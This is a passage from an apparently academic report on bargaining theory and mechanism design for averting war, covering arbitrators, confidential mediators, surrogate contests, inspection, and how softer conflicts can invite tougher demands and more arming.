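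The theorem also depends on its other conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal probability. A fixed price of 2 produces a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found efficient rules that induce honest reports and need no subsidy, but some traders expect to lose by taking part.

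Ownership also affects whether full efficiency is possible. In *Bargaining among partners* (2024), Loertscher and Marx study two partners who each own part of an asset and can buy each other out. If they have equal bargaining power, full efficiency is possible for a wide range of ownership shares. Each partner has a reason not to overstate the asset's value, because doing so helps a seller but hurts a buyer, and the partner may end up as either. A party to a conflict lacks this reason, because a reputation for strength helps it whatever share it starts with.

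### Why conflict is different from trade

The theorem does not apply directly to war, with peace in place of the sale, because the traders in the theorem do not know whether a deal would benefit them both. When a war is costly to both sides, they know that some division of the prize is always better for both than fighting.

For traders, this knowledge is enough to solve the problem. If the seller's value is certain to be below 0.4 and the buyer's is certain to be above 0.6, they can agree on a price of 0.5 without reporting anything. The same approach works in a conflict if one division of the prize is acceptable to every possible type on both sides. But the sides may know that an acceptable division exists without knowing which one it is. In the two-strength example, a strong side facing a weak one needs at least 0.68 of the prize, and a weak side facing a strong one can get at most 0.32,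 so no single division suits both situations.

Conflict also differs from trade in when private information matters. A buyer's value determines how much it gains from a deal, so a rule can separate eager buyers from reluctant ones by offering a better chance of a sale at a higher price. A state's strength, by contrast, determines how much it gets if there is no deal. Fey and Kenkel (2019) emphasize this difference in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* Once the parties have settled, half of a territory is worth the same to a strong state as to a weak one, so both would choose the same terms from any list of peaceful settlements.

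Finally, a trader in the theorem decides only once whether to take part. Fey and Ramsay doubt that sovereign states can bind themselves in this way, so they require voluntary agreements. Each side must always have some action that leads either to war or to a settlement at least as good for it as war. A state that refuses the terms may not have to fight, because the other side may give in, as Denmark did in 1940. But no procedure may force a state to accept less than it expects from war, and the state may base that expectation on anything it has learned during the talks.

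### If only the costs are uncertain

Fey and Ramsay begin with disputes in which both sides know the odds of victory, but neither knows how much the other would suffer in a war. Their example is Britain in the 1930s, which was fairly well informed about Germany's armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go. In such disputes, a simple procedure always avoids war by giving side 1 a share equal to its chance of winning, *p*, and side 2 the rest.

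A side that refuses this division and fights can expect a payoff equal to its chance of winning minus its cost of fighting, which is never more than it was offered. This holds however large the costs are and whatever each side believes about them. Neither side has to report its cost, so neither can gain by lying about it. An arbitrator could propose the division and let each side accept or reject it.

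Splitting the savings from peace equally, by contrast, rewards lies about costs because each side's share depends on the costs reported. Under the fixed division, the side that would suffer less in a war does not get a larger share for it, but it still does better than it would by fighting.

Fey and Ramsay also show that no peaceful procedure can reward a side for having low costs of fighting. If nobody ever fights, every type on a side must expect the same share, because otherwise types expecting less would imitate types expecting more. Suppose either side's cost might be as low as zero. A side 1 with no costs will not accept less than *p*, its chance of winning, and a side 2 with no costs will not accept less than 1 − *p*. Those two shares add up to the whole prize, so every type must expect a share exactly equal to its side's chance of winning. If both sides know that neither cost can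 be below 0.05, and the odds are even, both would accept any fixed share for side 1 from 0.45 to 0.55.

Outside this special case, a side with lower costs can expect strictly more than one with higher costs, but only if there is some chance of war. In every equilibrium of every procedure, the side with lower costs expects at least as much and is at least as likely to end up fighting.

The parties may not use a peaceful procedure even when one exists. When one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in Fearon's model, it may prefer to offer less than its opponent's share and gamble that the opponent's costs are high. Other procedures can end peacefully. Fey and Ramsay cite a model by Leventoğlu and Tarar in which the sides take turns making offers and either may go to war at any point. This model has an equilibrium without war, even though one side's cost is uncertain. A softening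 agreement can avoid the gamble by fixing the division before anyone makes an offer.

All of this depends on both sides agreeing about *p*. They might agree when the outcome of a fight depends on things everyone can observe, such as how much computing power each side has. But if each side has private information about its own strength, neither knows the fair odds.

### If strength is uncertain

In 1973, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself but, according to Fey and Ramsay, were uncertain how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. This kind of uncertainty is harder to deal with because one side's private information also changes what a war is worth to the other.

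The two-strength example shows the problem with little mathematics. A strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.8, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.12. Suppose some rule always settles this dispute without a fight.

1. Since there is never a fight, a side's true strength has no effect on what it gets from a given report. If reporting strength brought a larger expected share than reporting weakness, every weak side would claim to be strong. An honest rule must therefore give both types the same expected share.
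2. A strong side can expect to win 0.65 of the time. After the cost of 0.12, fighting is worth 0.53 to it, so it will not take part for less.
3. By the first step, a weak side must then expect at least 0.53 as well, although it would have settled for 0.23.
4. The same is true of the other side. Together, the two sides need 1.06, and the prize is worth only 1.

No rule under which both sides report honestly can meet these requirements, so by the revelation principle, no other procedure can either. This includes lotteries, because a lottery would have to give both types the same odds to remove the reason to lie, and a strong side would then rather fight.

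A guaranteed settlement becomes possible if fighting is more destructive. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by *c*, a strong side expects 0.65 − *c* from war. It accepts half of the prize if that expected payoff is at most 0.50, so *c* must be at least 0.15. If *c* is smaller, every procedure carries some risk of war. Once *c* reaches 0.15, the sides can divide the prize equally without asking how strong anyone is.

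The costs need not be equal, as long as they total at least 0.30. For example, if war costs side 1 only 0.10 and side 2 0.20, a strong side 1 needs 0.55 and a strong side 2 needs 0.45. A fixed division of 0.55 to 0.45 satisfies both.

Fey and Ramsay prove the general result for any number of possible strengths between a minimum and a maximum. They calculate the strongest side 1's average chance of winning against every strength side 2 might have, then subtract side 1's average chance of winning when side 2 is at its strongest. A procedure that always ends in peace exists only if the combined costs of war are at least as large as this difference. In the two-strength example, the difference is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

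The threshold depends on how tempting war is to a strong side. If each side is strong with probability *s*, and a strong side beats a weak one with probability *q*, the cost to each side must be at least (1 − *s*)(*q* − 1/2). Here are some values:

| Chance that a side is strong | Chance that strong beats weak | Lowest cost to each side that allows guaranteed peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
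| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

Peace is hardest to guarantee when strong sides are rare and their advantage is large. A strong side then expects to meet a weak opponent and win, so it demands a lot, and any weak side can make the same demand. When most sides are strong, a strong side expects a hard fight and asks for less. With a 0.6 chance that each side is strong, the original cost of 0.12 is just enough to guarantee peace.

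Destructive wars are therefore easier to rule out completely than milder ones. This complicates the design of softening agreements, because making the parties' fallback less destructive may also make it harder to guarantee that they never use it.

### What the sides learn, and when they can refuse

Even when fighting is costly enough for both sides to settle, a procedure can fail by revealing too much about an opponent's strength. Suppose fighting costs each side 0.15 and the rule divides the prize equally. A strong side accepts because it doesn't know whether its opponent is strong or weak. If it learned that its opponent was weak, it would expect 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 from war and would refuse to settle for half. It would still accept half only if fighting cost each side at least 0.30.

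A simulated war that reveals each side's strength to the other could therefore undo a settlement that would otherwise have held. Fey and Ramsay's condition accounts for this by comparing each side's settlement with what that side would expect from war after seeing the terms. A fixed division is safe because its terms don't depend on how strong either side is, so seeing them reveals nothing about the other side's strength.

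Binding commitments to accept the result prevent a strong side from backing out once it learns that its opponent is weak, but they do not remove the shortage of 0.06. The calculation depends only on a side knowing its own strength when it decides whether to join. Even if commitments were perfectly enforceable, a strong side would still refuse a deal that gives it less than 0.53. If the sides sign before they know their own strength, they do not yet have this reason to refuse.

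*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu, 2021) states that when leaders decide for their states, peace can be guaranteed only if the prize is worth at least the sum of what the strongest type on each side expects from war. Liu also finds that audience costs, the penalties leaders face at home for backing down, do not affect whether peace can be guaranteed. Without war, every type of leader still gets the same payoff after these penalties, because any type with a lower payoff would copy a type with a higher one.

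A leader who escapes part of the cost of war makes peace harder. If the leaders in the two-strength example bear only half of the cost, 0.06 instead of 0.12, a strong side's leader demands 0.59 of the prize, and two such demands total 1.18, more than the whole prize. An AI agent that bargains for a principal but does not count all of the principal's losses would have the same effect.

Uncertainty about one side is much less of a problem than uncertainty about both. Suppose everyone knows side 1 is weak, but only side 2 knows its own strength. A strong side 2 needs 0.68, and side 1 expects an average of 0.23 from fighting. The total is 0.91, so a fixed division that gives side 2 0.70 and side 1 0.30 guarantees peace. If everyone knows side 1 is strong, it needs 0.53, a strong side 2 needs 0.38, and the total is again 0.91. In this example, it would be enough for one side to prove how strong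 it is to guarantee peace.

But the sides still have to choose a peaceful procedure. If side 1 is known to be weak and can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it does better on average by risking the low offer of 0.38, as in Slantchev and Tarar's model. War then happens half the time, although both sides would have accepted a different, peaceful division.

Fey and Ramsay show that their results also hold in some more complicated settings, such as when a war may be interrupted for more talks or a settlement may waste part of the prize. But the results depend on either side being able to start a war alone. If war required the consent of both sides, a strong side could no longer use the threat of fighting to reject a settlement, and peace would be easier to guarantee.

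### Paying for peace

A third party can cover the shortage with a subsidy. In the two-strength example, a subsidy of 0.06 would raise the total to 1.06, so each side could get 0.53. Both types on both sides would accept, and nobody would have a reason to lie because everyone would get the same amount. In Fey and Ramsay's general formula, the smallest sufficient subsidy is the cost threshold minus the actual combined costs of war, which here is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06.

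The subsidy is much smaller than the 0.24 that a war would destroy, so a third party that would suffer from the war might be glad to pay it. But the two sides cannot raise the money themselves, because any contribution would reduce the contributor's gain from the settlement, and a strong side has no gain to spare.

The necessary subsidy grows as the cost of war falls. If fighting cost almost nothing, the subsidy would be close to 0.30 in this example. In the worst cases, it can approach the value of the whole prize. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a superpower or an international organization might pay it. Liu leaves subsidies out of the analysis on the grounds that they could be too large to be politically feasible.

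### Better terms only at the risk of war

Without a subsidy, a strong side may still be able to get more than a weak one, but only if there is some risk of war. Jeffrey Banks showed this in *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games* (1990) for disputes in which only one side has private information. He proved that whatever procedure the parties use, the more the informed side expects from war, the more it gets from a settlement and the more likely it is to fight. Fey and Ramsay, who build on his work, found that only part of this remains true when both sides have private information. A stronger side still never expects less overall than a weaker one, but its settlements are not always better.

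Fey and Kenkel went further in the one-sided case. They considered procedures in which only the informed side's strength is random. If two types of the informed side both settle for certain, they must get the same terms, or the type with the worse terms would imitate the other. So in every equilibrium, the weaker types settle on identical terms and the types too strong to accept those terms go to war, as if the other side had made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Rounds of offers and counteroffers therefore cannot produce any outcome that an ultimatum could not.

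If states choose their way of bargaining to suit themselves, crises with an ultimatum should be no more likely to end in war than other crises. Fey and Kenkel checked this against historical cases and found that crises with an ultimatum were, if anything, slightly less likely to escalate to war, though the difference was not statistically significant.

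## How the cost of conflict keeps reports honest

When no rule can guarantee peace, a rule can still make war rare by giving a side that claims to be strong better terms along with a higher risk of a fight. A strong side accepts the risk to get the better terms. A weak side would probably lose the fight, so it may do better by admitting its weakness. Economists call this screening. Car insurers do it when they offer a lower premium with a higher deductible, which appeals most to drivers who expect few accidents.

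In the two-strength example, a strong side that fights a strong opponent expects 0.38, while a weak side that has posed as strong expects only 0.08 from the same fight. Screening relies on this difference of 0.30.

### The best rule an arbitrator can enforce

*Conflict and the Social Contract* (Bester and Wärneryd, 2006) derives the rule that makes war least likely when each side is either strong or weak. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) uses the same rule as a benchmark for what peacemakers with less power can achieve.

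In their model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and war shrinks it to *θ*. Each side is strong with probability *q*. Equally matched sides expect half of what is left after a war, and a strong side facing a weak one expects a larger share, *p*. The sides report their strength privately to an arbitrator, who either imposes a division or steps aside and lets them fight. Two ratios determine the best rule:

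- *λ* = *q*/(1 − *q*) is the odds that a side is strong.
- *γ* = (*pθ* − 1/2)/(1/2 − *θ*/2) compares two things a strong side could get by fighting instead of splitting the prize equally: its gain against a weak opponent and its loss against a strong one.

If *λ* is at least *γ*, an equal split always prevents a fight. If *λ* is between *γ*/2 and *γ*, fights happen only when both sides claim to be strong, and then only some of the time. If *λ* is below *γ*/2, two strong sides always fight, and so do some pairs with one strong and one weak side.

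In the two-strength example, a strong side gains 0.18 by fighting a weak opponent instead of taking half, and loses 0.12 by fighting a strong one, so *γ* is 1.5. Strong and weak sides are equally common, so *λ* is 1. This is the middle case, and the formulas give the following rule:

| Reports | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Equal split |
| One strong, one weak | 0.64 to the strong claimant, 0.36 to the other |
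| Both strong | A fight with probability 2/3, otherwise an equal split |

Both sides are strong in a quarter of disputes, so one dispute in six ends in war. The average waste is 0.04, compared with 0.24 if the sides always fought.

A strong side that joins expects 0.64 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it has a 1/3 chance of 0.50 and a 2/3 chance of 0.38, which average 0.42. Overall, it expects (0.64 + 0.42)/2 = 0.53, exactly what it expects from war. The participation constraint therefore holds with equality, which economists call binding.

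The weak side's truth-telling constraint also binds, meaning that it expects the same payoff whether it reports honestly or claims strength. If it is honest, it expects (0.50 + 0.36)/2 = 0.43. If it claims strength, it gets 0.64 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it has a 1/3 chance of 0.50 and a 2/3 chance of 0.08, which average 0.22, so its overall expected payoff is (0.64 + 0.22)/2 = 0.43. A strong side has no incentive to claim weakness, since doing so and accepting the terms would lower its expected payoff from 0.53 to 0.43.

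The two binding constraints explain why the probability of a fight has to be 2/3. Under guaranteed peace, both types had to expect 0.53, so the prize was 0.06 too small. Suppose instead that two sides who both claim strength fight with probability *f*. A weak liar meets a strong opponent half the time and does 0.30 worse in the fight than a strong side would, so the rule can keep a weak side's expected payoff 0.15*f* below a strong side's. But the fights also destroy 0.06*f* of the prize on average. The net gain is 0.09*f*, which makes up the 0.06 shortage when *f* is 2/3.

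When strong sides are rarer, the arbitrator needs more fights to keep weak sides honest. If a quarter of sides are strong, two strong sides always fight and uneven pairs fight 5 times in 11, so about 23% of disputes end in a fight.

With more than two possible strengths, the best rule can be much less regular. Bester and Wärneryd computed an example with four equally likely strengths in which war destroys a fifth of the prize. Two sides of the second-lowest strength always fight each other, but a side of that strength fights the strongest side only about 35% of the time. A stronger side never has a lower overall risk of a fight than a weaker one, but the risk in particular pairings follows no simple order.

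All these rules depend on nobody being able to veto the terms after hearing them. In the two-strength example, a strong side awarded 0.64 can infer that its opponent is weak, and would then rather fight for 0.68.

### A mediator who can only recommend

Unlike an arbitrator, a mediator can only recommend a division, and either side can respond by going to war. Hörner and colleagues nevertheless proved that, in their model, a mediator can prevent exactly as many wars as an arbitrator.

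The mediator does this by sometimes hiding from a strong side that its opponent is weak. When one side reports strength and the other weakness, the mediator recommends a share of 0.68 for the strong side with probability 7/9 and an equal split with probability 2/9. The strong side's average share is 0.64, the same as under arbitration. When both sides report strength, the mediator recommends an equal split with probability 1/3, and otherwise walks away and they fight.

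A strong side that hears "0.68" knows its opponent is weak, but it cannot do better by fighting. If it hears "half", it cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. The chance that the opponent is weak is (2/9)/(2/9 + 1/3) = 0.4, so war is worth 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.38 = 0.50, and the strong side has no reason to refuse half.

This works only if the mediator hears each side in private and keeps what they say confidential. Hörner and colleagues connect this to shuttle diplomacy, in which a go-between meets the parties separately, as Henry Kissinger did in the Middle East in the 1970s. If the sides told each other their strengths directly, a strong side facing an admittedly weak one would always insist on 0.68. Sides would then gain more by claiming to be strong, so more fights would be needed to discourage false claims.

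| Procedure in the two-strength example | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| No exchange of information, best fixed division | 1/2 |
| Open talks with honest reports | 3/14 |
| Confidential mediator | 1/6 |
| Arbitrator who can enforce terms | 1/6 |

The fixed division in the first row is 0.68 to 0.32. Both types of the favoured side and a weak opponent accept it, but a strong opponent fights. The second row assumes one meeting at which both sides speak at the same time. Hörner and colleagues could not rule out that longer talks would do better, though they found no improvement when they simulated a second round.

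At the cost of war used in the example, confidentiality prevents wars only if the chance that a side is strong is between about 43% and 60%. Above that range an equal split is enough, and below it open talks do as well as a mediator. Hörner and colleagues point out that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in shuttle diplomacy when the private information concerned only the costs of war.

The mediator's hardest task is to walk away when both sides claim to be strong. If the rule works, both claims are true, and each side would rather have half of the prize than a war worth 0.38. A mediator who wants peace will therefore be tempted to propose the equal split every time, but if the parties expect that, every weak side will claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may do no better than open talks. An arbitrator who cannot commit to quitting does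 worse, because no arrangement would then be acceptable to both sides.

### Replacing the fight with something cheaper

A softening agreement could replace the fight that follows two claims of strength, most simply with a coin toss. Suppose a strong claimant still gets 0.64 when facing a weak one, but a coin toss decides who gets the prize whenever both sides claim strength.

A weak side that lies now expects (0.64 + 0.50)/2 = 0.57 if its opponent is honest, compared with 0.43 for telling the truth. All weak sides therefore claim strength, every dispute ends in a coin toss, and every side expects 0.50. A strong side can get 0.53 from war, so it refuses to join. Reducing the 0.64 doesn't solve the problem, because weak sides gain by lying as long as a strong claimant gets more than half from a weak one. If it gets only half, strong sides still refuse to join.

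Penalizing claims of strength does not restore honesty either if the penalty is the same for everyone. For example, the agreement could destroy part of the prize whenever both sides claim strength. An honest strong side would lose as much as a lying weak one, so both would still expect the same payoff from claiming strength.

Now suppose the replacement is a contest that costs nothing but depends on real strength. As in war, a strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.8, whatever the two have reported. When both sides claim strength, the agreement uses the contest with probability 0.4 and otherwise splits the prize equally. When only one side claims strength, that side gets 0.56 of the prize.

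An honest weak side expects (0.50 + 0.44)/2 = 0.47. If it claims to be strong, it gets 0.56 from a weak opponent. Against a strong opponent, it has a 0.6 chance of getting half the prize and a 0.4 chance of a contest it wins one time in five, for an average of 0.38. Lying therefore yields (0.56 + 0.38)/2 = 0.47, the same as honesty. A strong side expects (0.56 + 0.50)/2 = 0.53, just enough to make it join.

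| What may follow two claims of strength | Weak side, honest | Weak side, lying | Strong side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fight | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.53 | Honest reports, average waste of 0.04 |
| Coin toss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.50 once the weak lie | Strong sides refuse |
| Contest that tracks real strength | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Honest reports, no waste |

*The first two lines use a share of 0.64 for a strong claimant facing a weak one, and the third uses 0.56. The figures for a weak side assume an honest opponent.*

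The contest guarantees a settlement without contradicting the earlier impossibility result. That result assumes that if nobody fights, a side's true strength has no effect on what it gets from a given report. The contest breaks this assumption because a weak side and a strong side that make the same claim have different chances of winning.

The contest can also be rare. Both parties claim to be strong in a quarter of disputes, and the contest follows 40% of those double claims, so they hold it in one dispute in ten. If the contest accurately reflects strength, they could instead hold it every time and skip the reports, which is the original idea of a simulated war. But if simulations are expensive or expose secrets, honest reports can settle the other nine in ten disputes without one.

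A harmless contest is also easier to carry out than a war, because the mediator has no humanitarian reason to cancel a contest that destroys nothing. A mediator who must let two strong sides fight a war knows that both would prefer to split the prize.

Softening makes enforcement more important. A strong side offered 0.56 against a weak opponent would rather go to war for 0.68, and the mediator can no longer prevent this by hiding the opponent's weakness. To average 0.56, the mediator would have to recommend 0.68 one time in three and an equal split the rest of the time. A strong side offered half would then put the chance of a weak opponent at 10/19 and expect about 0.54 from war, so it would attack. The parties must therefore commit to accepting the terms before they learn them.

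These gains depend on real war remaining as costly as before for anyone who refuses the agreement. Suppose war itself cost each side 0.06 instead of 0.12. A strong side would then demand at least 0.59 to join. Under the best rule that relies on real fights, two strong sides would always fight, and uneven pairs would fight two times in three. War would break out in 7 disputes out of 12, and the average waste would rise from 0.04 to 0.07. Bester and Wärneryd proved that as the cost of war approaches zero, the chance of war under any honest and voluntary rule approaches at least the chance that at least one side is not of the weakest type, which is 3/4 in this example.

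### What the replacement has to measure

Bester and Wärneryd also proved that, under a rule that keeps reports honest, a strong side's expected payoff can exceed a weak side's by only a limited amount. This limit explains why the coin toss fails and the contest succeeds. In the two-strength example, it equals the chance that a strong claimant ends up in a fight, multiplied by the extra payoff that real strength brings in that fight.

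With real fights, a strong claimant fights one time in three and strength is worth 0.30 in a fight, so the gap can be 0.10, the difference between 0.53 and 0.43. With the contest, a strong claimant competes one time in five and strength is again worth 0.30, so the gap can be 0.06, the difference between 0.53 and 0.47. In a coin toss, real strength is worth nothing, so the gap must be zero.

In this calculation, war deters a weak party from lying because the liar is likely to lose. The destruction harms everyone but isn't needed for the deterrence. A surrogate outcome can therefore keep reports honest if a party that lied does worse in it than an honest party would, and if it happens often enough for that loss to outweigh what the lie gains elsewhere.

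A softened contest does not have to reproduce the odds of a real war. Suppose the parties hold a contest in every dispute, and a strong side beats a weak one only 56% of the time instead of 80%. A strong side expects (0.50 + 0.56)/2 = 0.53, which is enough for it to join. But a less accurate contest has to happen more often. If strength raises the chance of winning by only 0.15 instead of 0.30, the contest has to follow 80% of the cases in which both sides claim to be strong, instead of 40%.

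The same test applies to other kinds of private information, but the surrogate outcome has to depend on the information the sides are hiding. For example, a contest of strength cannot show which side would suffer more in a war. If the sides are hiding how much they would suffer, the fixed division that ignores reports is a better solution.

### Where a simulated war could get its inputs

If the two sides do not already know the odds of a war, someone has to measure their strength. Even a detailed simulation does not measure it if it runs on the parties' own unverified figures. A weak side could submit a strong side's figures and receive a strong side's odds, so the simulation is another lottery based on reports.

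One solution is to have the sides demonstrate their abilities instead of reporting them. Two AI agents that might attack each other's computer systems could send their actual attack and defence software to a closed test environment that both have inspected. Claiming to have a working attack would not help an agent that lacked one. Single combat had a similar advantage, since a champion had to fight.

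But a side can train for the test instead of for war, just as a ruler with a poor army could hire an excellent champion. The test may also leave out what makes a side strong, such as its allies or reserves. The 56% example shows that the parties can tolerate a lot of inaccuracy, but only if strong sides still expect to do well enough. A side whose real advantages don't count in the test will prefer a real war.

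The simulator's inputs could also come from inspection. Since each side wants to appear strong, inspectors mainly have to catch exaggeration. The simulator could count only the capabilities that a side has demonstrated, and each side could choose what to show. Lindsey (2015) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that this is often possible in practice, because soldiers and leaders have found many credible ways to reveal their capabilities without giving up much. In 1887, for instance, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a secret treaty with Austria to strengthen his negotiating position.

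Unlike a treaty, a secret weapon might stop working once a rival learns about it, so its owner may refuse to take part. *Belief Management and Optimal Arbitration* (2019) examines disputes in which information revealed during arbitration is useful in a later fight. The parties then guard their privacy more closely and try to manipulate what the other side learns, so the best procedure has to control what it reveals. Conditional disclosure, which shows information only to a party whose commitments meet stated conditions, could reduce the risk.

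For AI systems, inspectors would need access to more than hardware. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests that countries first agree on which model weights, code, training data and logs to share, with privacy protections so that no country has to hand over everything. It proposes starting with computing power, which leaves a measurable footprint. A simulator could use such measurements to check how many agents a side can run, but they would be a poor guide to how well those agents fight.

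Inspectors may not have to check every claim. Suppose the parties hold no contests, split the prize equally when their reports match, and give 0.56 of it to a side that claims to be strong when the other reports being weak. Inspectors check a random sample of the claims of strength, and a side caught lying forfeits the prize. A weak side that lies expects 0.53 if it isn't inspected and nothing if it is, while an honest one expects 0.47, so checking 12% of the claims is enough to make lying unprofitable. The inspectors do have to be accurate. A strong side expects 0.53, which is the least it will accept, so if inspectors sometimes mistake a strong side for a weak one, it will refuse to take part unless it gets better terms.

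Plans and resolve are harder to inspect than weapons, but if a software agent will decide when to attack and how long to hold out, the simulator can run a copy of it instead of asking its owner. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other before acting. In trust games, where one player has to decide whether to rely on another, a small enough sacrifice makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation. In a simulated war, the copy would have to be of the agent that would actually command the fight, and its owner would have a strong incentive to submit a more stubborn one.

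## Why cheaper conflict invites tougher demands

An owner makes a false report if it gives a simulator a more stubborn agent than the one it would send into a real conflict. An inspector can expose this by comparing the two programs. If the owner makes the real agent equally stubborn, the programs match, the report is true, and the inspector finds nothing wrong. But the owner might never have built such an agent if stubbornness were still dangerous.

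Demand inflation occurs when a party asks for more because it expects conflict to be less harmful. The same expectation may also lead it to arm more heavily. Economists call the general problem moral hazard, as when people with insurance take more risks. Better evidence does not help, because the party really is now as tough as it claims. A remedy has to remove the party's gain from being tough, or leave the decision to someone who would not gain from it.

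### Softer clashes and higher demands

In a game invented for this report, two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Each tells its agent to make either a moderate or a high demand, without seeing what the other has chosen. Both know all the payoffs, so neither has anything to lie about. One side's payoffs are as follows, and the other side's are the mirror image:

| | Other side's demand is moderate | Other side's demand is high |
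|---|---|---|
| Own demand is moderate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Own demand is high | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Suppose the other side makes a high demand with probability *h*. The average payoff is then 0.5 − 0.2*h* from a moderate demand and 0.7 − 1.2*h* from a high one. These are equal when *h* is 0.2, so if both sides make high demands 20% of the time, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. This is called a mixed equilibrium because the sides choose partly at random. Each side's expected payoff is 0.46, and 4% of disputes end in conflict.

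Now suppose a softening agreement replaces the conflict with a surrogate outcome worth 0.2 to each side. If both sides keep making demands as before, each expects 0.488. But while its opponent demands high only one time in five, a side can average 0.60 by always demanding high, compared with 0.46 from a moderate demand. Both sides therefore have a reason to demand high more often. If the opponent demands high with probability *h*, a high demand is now worth 0.7 − 0.5*h*, and it stops being better than a moderate demand only when *h* reaches 2/3. Each side then expects about 0.367, which is less than with no agreement.

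| Value of a clash to each side | Chance that a side demands high | Disputes that end in a clash | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 20% | 4% | 0.46 |
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 44% | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

In the upper part of the table, halving the damage makes clashes four times as common, so the average loss doubles. The loss stops growing once a clash is worth 0.3, the same as giving in. After that, both sides always demand high, and any further softening is a gain. The agreement is better than no agreement only if a clash is worth more than 0.46. A fair coin toss for the whole prize, worth 0.5 to each side, would remove the loss entirely, even though every dispute would end in a toss.

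The original game also has two pure equilibria, in which one side always demands high and gets 0.7, while the other always gives way and gets 0.3. Neither equilibrium involves a clash, so raising the payoff from a clash to 0.2 changes nothing. Demand inflation does harm when the sides are unsure who will yield, but without that uncertainty they would have little reason to soften conflicts.

The mixed equilibrium can arise without anyone calculating it. If many similar principals meet at random and copy whoever does best, the share of high demands will drift towards 2/3. But agents can also clash because they misjudge each other, as in the model by DiGiovanni and colleagues, in which each party acts on beliefs that may be wrong. If each side is confident that the other will yield, both demand high even when a clash gives each a payoff of −0.5. Because they already demand high, softening the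 clash can't raise their demands, and it improves each side's payoff by 0.7, from −0.5 to 0.2.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's desert agreement tries to prevent inflation by keeping the structure of the game the same for the commissions. In the symmetric equilibrium of the original dispute, each commission sends troops a quarter of the time. If the commissions treat a harmless clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war, they should also send leaders a quarter of the time.

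### Arming before the talks begin

A party that expects a softer conflict can also build up its strength. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models two sides that each decide in secret whether to arm before a dispute. Arming costs something and turns a weak side into a strong one. Each side then demands a share of the prize. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for plus half of anything left over. Otherwise they fight.

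In the two-strength example with an arming cost of 0.12, their formulas imply that, without talks, a strong side demands 0.68 and a weak side demands 0.32, so war occurs only when both sides are strong. Against a weak opponent, an armed side gets 0.68 and an unarmed side gets 0.50, so the gain from arming is 0.18. Against a strong opponent, an armed side gets 0.38 from war and an unarmed side gets 0.32 from giving in, so the gain is only 0.06. When half of all opponents are strong, the average gain is 0.12, exactly the cost of arming. Each side therefore arms half the time, and a quarter of disputes end in war.

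Now the sides can meet first and tell each other how strong they are. In the best open talks for this example, two strong sides settle on an equal split one time in seven instead of always fighting. If the sides still armed half the time, the talks would reduce the chance of war from 25% to 21%.

They don't, because the talks make arming more attractive. An armed side that settles with a strong opponent gets 0.50 instead of the 0.32 it would get unarmed, so arming gains it 0.18 when it avoids war and 0.06 when it fights. For arming to be worth no more than 0.12, an armed side must still go to war half the time. Since only six in seven meetings between strong sides now lead to war, such meetings must become more common. The chance that a side arms rises to 58%, and the chance of war rises to 29%.

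Meirowitz and colleagues proved that this happens with any unmediated talks that make peace more likely at each given level of arming, as long as the cost of arming is neither too low nor too high. With the numbers used here, the cost has to fall in a narrow range, between about 0.108 and 0.129.

The confidential mediator from the previous section has the opposite effect:

| Procedure | Chance of war if half of all sides arm | Chance that a side arms once arming adjusts | Chance of war once arming adjusts |
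|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Open talks | 21% | 58% | 29% |
| Confidential mediator | 17% | 45% | 18% |

Because the mediator sometimes conceals a side's weakness, weak sides do better than in open talks, while strong sides get no more on average than they would by fighting. The mediator sets these terms to stop weak sides from posing as strong. The terms also discourage weak sides from arming, because arming and posing as strong are both ways to get the better terms that strong sides receive. Meirowitz and colleagues proved that, in their model, no procedure that relies on the sides' reports and brings in no outside money does better, even one designed to discourage arming.

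The result still holds if there is a small chance that the mediator will fail to walk away when the rule calls for it, or that the parties will go back to bargaining afterwards. It applies to arming that the other side cannot see. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections would increase or reduce arming.

They note that strength in their model could represent resolve instead of weapons, and that a state can build resolve by appointing hawkish officials. Training an AI agent to be stubborn would be a comparable investment.

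The gap between what strong and weak sides expect also shows how much a softening agreement rewards arming. If half of all sides are strong and every dispute goes to an accurate simulated war, a strong side expects 0.65 and a weak one 0.35. This gap of 0.30 is as large as when every dispute ends in a real war, so simulating every war doesn't reduce the reward for arming. Under the rule that holds a harmless contest in only one dispute in ten, the two expect 0.53 and 0.47, which reduces the reward to 0.06.

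### Making war less destructive

Talks and mediators change how often wars happen, but not how much each war destroys. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, studied what happens when outsiders reduce that destruction, for instance by paying for reconstruction. In their model, only one side, the challenger, can arm, again in secret. The other side, the leader, then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

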